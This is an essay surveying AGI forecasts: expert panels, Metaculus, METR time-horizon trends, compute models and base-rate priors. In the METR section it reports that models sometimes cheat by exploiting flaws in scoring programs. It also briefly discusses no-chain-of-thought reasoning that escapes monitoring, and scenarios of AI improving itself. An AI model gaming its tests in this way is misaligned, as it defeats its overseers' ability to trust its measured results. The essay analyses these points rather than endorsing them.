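The expert panel that gave 2050 as its median date for AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025, asking five or six questions each time. In the first three surveys, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public responded. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and people who work on AI policy. They can earn $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

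Recruiting participants was no easier than for ordinary surveys. Murphy and colleagues list 4,013 candidates in the four fields, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Giving more weight to the underrepresented groups hardly changed the results, though weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

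Forecasts hardly differed between the four fields. This is some evidence against the view that people expect more from AI because they work in the industry, though only 20 respondents worked for one of the five best-known companies.

A footnote in the institute's post defines AGI differently from the question the panel answered. Under the footnote's definition, a system must beat the top human performance, not the 90th percentile, on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost. The question's wording, which appears with the results, is the right one to quote with the panel's date.

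Superforecasters' median date for AGI under this definition was 2047, three years before the experts'. Like the experts, they gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100, so they put roughly 40% on AGI by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given 20.5% to AGI by 2050. The forecasters and the definitions of AGI differ, but superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their probability in under four years.

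LEAP can also measure changes of mind, because it asks the same people again. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, it asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These rises can't be due to a change in who replied, which might explain part of the shift in AI Impacts' surveys.

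### Early results from the panel

The first outcomes suggest that the panel has underestimated AI progress. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so two or three lucky solutions would change the score a lot.

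The panel's forecast for FrontierMath became outdated just as quickly. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier in September 2026. The panel's question covered the three easier tiers, where AI has very probably passed 75% too.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with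 more than seven months of the year left.

The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, which fits badly with the forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so taking until 2030 would mean doubling about once every three years. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown in 2027 or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, which fits their short-term forecast of 3.5 hours much better.

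LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI predicts events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI's scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably matched them.

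Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects that conclusion in *Not So Fast*. Superforecasters last took the test in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. AI companies can also enter many models, and one may pass the superforecasters' estimated score by luck. The institute accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The panel also forecast AI *beating* superforecasters, not just matching them. Still, a straight-line projection seems to have done at least as well as the panel's three groups.

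These results should count against the panel, but less heavily than a list of them suggests. In 2026, events can disprove a forecast that AI will reach 75% by 2030 only if the forecast was too low. If any of the experts' 2030 forecasts were too high, nobody will know until 2030. So nearly all the early failures of a cautious panel will be underestimates, just as nearly all the early failures of confident company leaders are overestimates.

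### The question that asked for something else

In its first survey, LEAP described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress up to 2030. The rapid scenario came closest to what some company leaders had predicted. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

But the survey had not asked for those chances. It had asked what *percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expert's best answer is then

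0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

On the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, so the published figure could have been several times too high.

It could also have been about right, because many respondents may have misread the question and given their own probability. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted to making this mistake. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% can't be used as evidence of what experts believe about rapid progress.

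The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended asking the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report's main findings rely on several other questions, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't undermine the rest of the report. titotal would ask for the plain probability first and for the panel's vote separately, which would take respondents an extra minute and remove the confusion.

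Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objects that even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Someone who expects less still has to choose one of the three scenarios, and might start to think of such robots as the least that AI will achieve.

The panel's AGI question also depends on a future vote, but it asks for a probability, so it is harder to misread.

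### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it until the question closes. It scores forecasters once the outcome is clear, and publishes a combined "community prediction" before then. Its two best-known questions on AGI set out tests that a single system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system must pass a form of Turing test (judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a language test and on school-leaving mathematics, and learn to play the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, along with exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car.

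Definite tests are easier to judge than a phrase like "most cognitive work", but they tie the date to whichever test AI passes last. A system could do every office job and still fail because it couldn't build the car. In the comments on titotal's post, Bouchard gives Metaculus' median date for a reliable general household robot as mid-2032. In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. Because the two dates are so close, the robotics requirement may be delaying the forecast for general AI. The median for weakly general AI, which doesn't require a robot, was August 2028.

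Around the start of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported a Metaculus median of 2031 for the first general AI system. Over the next year and a half or so, the median moved more than a year later, while AI improved a great deal. Both forecasts put AGI roughly six years away. Forecasters may always name a similar number of years, as Scott Alexander suspects survey respondents do, or they may have kept learning that robots were harder than they had thought.

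About 1,900 people had forecast on that question by July 2026, which makes it one of the larger samples of opinion about AGI. But they chose to take part, and people who visit a forecasting site to discuss AGI probably take it more seriously than most. The published AGI dates come from this community, which is also less accurate than the "Pros", forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their records. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* compares both groups with AI forecasting programs on short-term questions. The Pros are ahead of the programs, which nearly match the community prediction.

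### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

The main argument for trusting superforecasters about AGI is that they have been right about other things. The 2022 tournament could test part of this argument, because the same people answered both short-term questions and questions about dangers to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

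The forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions held much the same range of long-term views as the less accurate ones, so listening only to the accurate ones would not have settled the argument. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasting, since nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. Thirty-eight questions are also a noisy measure of skill, so the test could easily have missed a modest correlation.

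The AI Digest survey found something similar on a question closer to AGI. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores on AI tests than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect HLMI to take decades, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores don't show whether that doubt is justified.

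Some skill may carry over to long-term questions, since people who state their uncertainty honestly and change their minds when the evidence changes should forecast better over any time span. But superforecasters developed their judgement on questions about world politics, where forecasts of little change are usually right. The same caution led them to give a 2.3% chance to AI winning an Olympiad gold medal, which it did within three years. Sarma and colleagues regard applying these methods to long-term questions as an unsolved problem.

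Better evidence should arrive by 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Their Brier scores on this question will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and 0.0001 and 0.008 if he doesn't. LEAP will probably provide more evidence than this single question, because it is putting five or six questions a month to the same people for at least three years. That comes to about 200 questions, many of which will be resolved by the end of the decade.

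## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, but extending the recent trend from the same starting point would have given early 2027. Trend extrapolation replaces most of a forecaster's judgement with arithmetic. The forecaster still has to choose what to measure, which years to include and what level counts as success, and these choices can move the date by years.

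### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluator METR publishes the best-known series. Kwa, West and colleagues built it from 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. A computer can score every task.

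They then had skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock, and used the average of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For each model, they fitted a curve that gives its chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

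Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

### From a horizon to a date

If the trend continues, the horizon at a future date *t* is

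*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the starting date *t*₀ and *d* is the doubling time. To find when AI will reach a target, count the doublings needed and multiply by *d*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long. Reaching it would take 4.97 doublings. METR gave three doubling times, each for a trend line starting at a different date.

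| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |

Changing only the years used to fit the trend moves the forecast date by almost 18 months. A fit to recent years is better if progress really sped up, but it includes few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend from 2024 to early 2025 because it was based on seven models.

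An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true figure was half of 320 minutes, AI needs one more doubling, which delays the date by about four months at the middle rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the dates calculated from those two ends are about nine months apart.

In March 2026, METR corrected its fitted curves, which an extra term had made slightly too shallow, exaggerating the horizons of the strongest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By the same arithmetic as above, a 20% cut delays a one-month horizon by about six weeks at the middle rate. The delay is slightly longer once the trend's slope is adjusted, because the correction lowered recent models' horizons more than those of older models.

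The models that followed were still ahead of all three lines. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the formula gives a horizon of 6.8 to 9.2 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes, even after the correction. The last model in the series, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, reached 17.4 hours in April 2026, when the formula gives at most about 15. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

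*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extended the series in October. Using models since 2023, it estimated a doubling time of 129 days and projected a one-month horizon in September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. Using all models since 2019, it projected November 2028. This is later than the July 2028 in the table because the paper's trend line passes below the latest models, while the worked example starts from one of them.

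### Problems at the long end

METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR or its experts estimated the lengths of the rest. METR thinks about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks are among the longest because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough method suggests reducing those horizons by 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

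No task in METR's enlarged test set is longer than 30 hours, so forecasting a 167-hour horizon means extending the trend to longer tasks than any tested, as well as into future years. METR reported in its *February 2026 progress report* that AI could already do nearly all the tasks in the set.

A few tasks can also change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models passed through in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even by accident. METR tested for this by leaving out its public tasks. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That moved it from above all three lines to between the middle and slow ones. Anthropic told METR that it had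 not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate.

A model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR edited the Opus 4.6 results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

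METR's choice of tasks also affects the measured speed of progress. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to pass a task. METR's staff review suspicious attempts and can change the score. The measured horizon is lower if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes, especially near the top of the range, where there are few other tasks to dilute the effect. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored such attempts, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

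Even if tasks are timed accurately, the same proportional increase in length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than any in the set should follow the same pattern. A one-month horizon could arrive much sooner if difficulty levels off again for longer tasks, or much later if it rises steeply.

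### Reliability and real jobs

Failing half of all assignments is too unreliable for most jobs, so Kwa and colleagues also computed the horizon at 80% success, which was four to six times shorter than at 50%. It doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days, so requiring 80% success mainly delays the forecast date. For a fivefold gap, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at the middle rate. Malo and colleagues, who fitted the 80% series separately, forecast that the horizon would reach one month between September 2028 and August 2030.

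The similar growth rate at 80% reliability is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent measurements (METR, 2026). Nobody has measured horizons at higher reliability levels well, because that would take many more very short tasks.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. If an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. For the last model in METR's series, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR's own curve, fitted to the same model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, would give only about three and a half minutes. Whether such short horizons matter depends on how easy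 it is to check the AI's work. A company can use unreliable AI to write code if tests readily catch the mistakes, but it can't use it that way to run a power station.

It is harder to measure how well results on test tasks carry over to whole jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and involve no colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing circumstances or scarce resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates. This suggests that AI will manage real work later than test tasks of the same length, but not that its progress on real work has stopped. However, even the messiest tasks in the set were much tidier than most jobs.

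The people METR timed were also new to each project. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a month of a newcomer's work is 9 to 33 hours for an experienced employee. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore handle only tasks that would take that employee one to four days, and it would fail at half of them.

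In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AI most effectively where a computer can check the answer, so it makes sense that judgement lags behind.

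*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares these trends with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI for research. It finds that the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Naam concludes that the popular charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities and future growth. His evidence is closer to what forecasters want to know than any test result. But four months is a short period, and staff who trust AI more will probably give it harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The data are a good reason to expect AI's performance on real work to lag behind its test results, but they are too limited to establish a separate trend.

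### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests without timing people. It estimates how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so models given different tests can be compared on a single scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154 in November 2025, with an error range of about 152 to 158.

Because the index draws on so many tests, a few odd tasks distort it less. But its scores have no meaning outside its own scale. Nobody knows what score AGI would get, so the index can show whether progress is speeding up but can't be used on its own to predict when AI will reach a milestone.

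It does show a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The two measures aren't fully independent, since they cover many of the same models and favour work that a computer can check. Still, their agreement is a reason to prefer the recent windows in the worked example, which point to a date in 2027 rather than 2028.

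Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from METR's data without converting it into hours. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's original plot. METR's line may therefore track general ability at these tasks, with hours as an approximate label. If so, the steady rise is more trustworthy than the claim that a particular model can do twelve-hour tasks.

### Compute-based models

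Before time horizons existed, the most influential extrapolations used computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated, for each future year, how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and how much anyone could afford. In the report, transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

Cotra used analogies with biology to estimate how much computation would be needed. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and learn a profession, which gives 10²⁴ operations. If AI instead had to repeat all the learning done by evolution, it might need about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave some weight to both figures but gave most to estimates in between, which were based on how much data it would take to train an artificial neural network about as capable as a brain.

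Three trends then close the gap: chips get cheaper, better algorithms need less computation for the same result, and companies spend more. Suppose, in round numbers close to hers, that the first two each double the effective computation a dollar buys every two and a half years, and that spending doubles every two years. The effective computation companies can afford then doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year, and grows tenfold every 2.6 years. Once spending reaches the most an economy can support, each tenfold increase takes more than four years.

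The biological estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the choice between them moves the date by decades. The model's main weakness is that its target is a guess, although price trends for chips are fairly well understood. Cotra's median in 2020 was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. The revision owed more to this change of target than to new data on chips. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models are now in the 2030s.

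### How extrapolations of AI have turned out

Extrapolations of test scores have been fairly accurate over short distances when they average many tests. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. His predictions of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tests, were off by an average of 6 percentage points, while his predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of 18. AI Impacts' survey respondents were likewise better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones.

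Owen's test used past data, which made it easier than a real forecast. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues made their predictions in advance. They used release dates to predict a general measure of model quality, then used that measure to predict scores on tests of AI agents. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, which was too high by almost as much as the AI Digest forecasters' median. An automatic method did about as well as human judgement here, as the simple trend rule did in the 2022 tournament.

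Over longer periods, trend lines have underestimated time horizons. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight were above the line, and the typical one had a horizon 3.6 times as long as predicted. At a doubling time of seven months, that is an error of about a year. The eight results are better treated as one large miss than as eight separate ones, because they all follow from the same change of pace.

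A more recent forecast missed by even more. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the longest tasks AI can do without writing out its reasoning would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This ability matters because written reasoning lets people monitor what a model is doing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's model probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly everything in the test set, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes was above the forecast for 2028.

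The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, made the opposite error. In it, AI takes over programming by early 2027 and then improves itself to superintelligence within the year. In one of its forecasts, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before. A forum user, tdko, pointed out in August 2025 that this curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while the newest model, GPT-5, had reached 25 minutes. Even in May 2026, METR's highest figure was just over three hours. The scenario also included a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, a score AI hadn't reached by the end of December.

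AI 2027 graded its own predictions for 2025 in early 2026, which few forecasters do. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of its predictions about events and products were on schedule. At that pace, the automation of programming would come 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 instead of March 2027.

Their dates have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the scenario itself, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. In April 2026 he forecast an Automated Coder by mid-2028. That is an easier milestone than AGI, so the date isn't directly comparable with 2030, but he had clearly become more confident of fast progress again over the winter. A forecaster who checks predictions against events and revises in both directions is easier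 to trust than one whose date is always two years away, though such large revisions within a year also show how weakly the evidence constrains the date.

Progress has recently been faster than straight lines on a logarithmic plot predicted, but slower than a line that curved upward predicted. A forecaster in 2025 would have done best with a straight line somewhat steeper than the long-run average. This is useful for the next year or two, but nobody has tested a time-horizon forecast over a decade, because the measure is less than two years old.

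### Reasons for the trend to speed up

A person who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year project, so each doubling of task length may require less additional skill as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could in principle have an infinite time horizon. If so, the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

Suppose that from November 2025 each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 130.8 days. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

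130.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 130.8 / 0.1 = 1,308 days.

AI would reach a one-month horizon only four months sooner, in May 2027 instead of September, but would then reach a horizon of any length by June 2029. The steady 10% reduction is an invented assumption. METR found that ordinary exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 better than a curve of this kind but, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues, the data are too sparse to rule out other shapes. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about whether AI in 2030 will be a much better programming tool or will be able to complete tasks of any length.

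AI's growing role in AI research is the most likely cause of such a speed-up, and the best direct evidence for this is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the assessment, which took eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and drew on staff interviews and results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave little weight to staff claims that AI made them up to twelve times as fast.

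This finding matters more than another high test score because it concerns the research that produces those scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that it surprised METR's team and puts AI research several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, even though test scores had fallen behind that scenario. He thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI can improve itself without people.

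METR adds substantial caveats. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers mostly have to trust METR. Researchers also told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely contributes on its own.

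### Reasons for the trend to slow down

Some of the recent growth in time horizons may be temporary. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that horizons began growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of computing budgets, so companies could multiply it quickly without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

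If we take the unreliable 17.4-hour figure for April 2026 at face value, tenfold growth a year leads to a one-month horizon in April 2027, while threefold growth a year delays it to April 2028.

Limited budgets can also end a trend. Kwa and colleagues note that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. If that had continued, the largest runs of 2026 would use hundreds of millions of times as much computation as those of 2018, far beyond anything that exists. The earlier growth came from a one-time move by companies from cheap experiments to expensive ones.

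Electricity, chips and training data could also run short. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that supplies would still allow a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, with electricity the tightest limit. If that is right, physical limits are more likely to slow progress in the 2030s than earlier. Companies may also choose to slow down, as Anthropic briefly did.

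The 2026 evidence for a slowdown comes mostly from outside the standard tests, in OpenAI's data on real research and METR's tasks that require judgement. In its investigation inside Anthropic, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the twelve months to November 2027. METR wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. The finding gives some support to two of the three dates in the worked example, February and September 2027. It doesn't extend to the 2030s, when most compute-based forecasts and many experts expect the milestones that matter more.

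## Base rates and reference classes

Base rates come from cases other than AI, such as how often research fields have reached their most ambitious goals, whereas trend extrapolation starts from measurements of AI. A forecaster can therefore use base rates without understanding how AI works. However, nobody has built AGI, so dividing past successes at building it by past attempts would give a probability of zero.

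### The inside and outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished an inside view from an outside view. Someone taking the inside view studies the case itself, including the plan, the people and the progress so far. Someone taking the outside view asks how similar cases turned out.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a textbook he was writing with colleagues in Israel. After about a year, their estimates of the time remaining ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's expert on curricula how other teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still estimated about two years himself, and the team took eight more years to finish the book.

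Kahneman argues for starting from the outside view because a plan allows only for the obstacles the planners foresee, while the record of other projects also includes the illnesses, quarrels and dead ends that nobody foresaw. He recommends taking the base rate first and then adjusting it for whatever is unusual about the case. The order matters because people tend to adjust too little from wherever they start.

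A company leader who says that AGI is one or two years away because the next models look good is taking an inside view. An outside view is harder to take for AGI than it was for the curriculum expert, who could remember teams that had finished their textbooks. A forecaster of AGI has only failed attempts to count.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance that an unbroken run of results will continue. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures.

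Suppose AI research has the same chance *p* of producing AGI each year, but nobody knows what *p* is. Before seeing any evidence, treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so after *n* failures each value of *p* deserves weight in proportion to (1 − *p*)^*n*. The integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*k* + 1), so the chance of *m* more failures is

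∫(1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next *m* years:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will have had 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI is then 4/75, or about 5%, within the next 4 years and 10/81, or about 12%, within the next 10. The chance reaches 50% after 71 more years, in 2097.

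These figures are probably too high for a forecaster who knows nothing else. With *n* = 0, the formula gives the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, and people could have known this in 1956. Because the rule's starting probability is so high, 70 failures are not enough to bring the estimate down to a sensible level.

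Counting in months instead of years makes the starting point even stranger, with a 99% chance of success in the first ten years. But it hardly changes a forecast made now. After 840 months without AGI, the chance of AGI within the next 120 months is 12.5%, almost the same as when counting in years.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but replaces the starting point. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A prior is a probability held before looking at some body of evidence. Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because he bases it on common sense and the history of technology, but leaves out everything researchers have learned about how to build AI.

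If the first year of research had a chance of 1/*N*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success within the next *m* is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice was 300, which means a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, that gave a chance of 16/379, or about 4%, of AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the chance for the first year. A 4% chance in the first year would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 15%.

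Past failure should lower the forecast of someone who thought AGI would be easy much more than that of someone who always expected it to take centuries. Seventy failed years lower Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that a forecast well below 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard.

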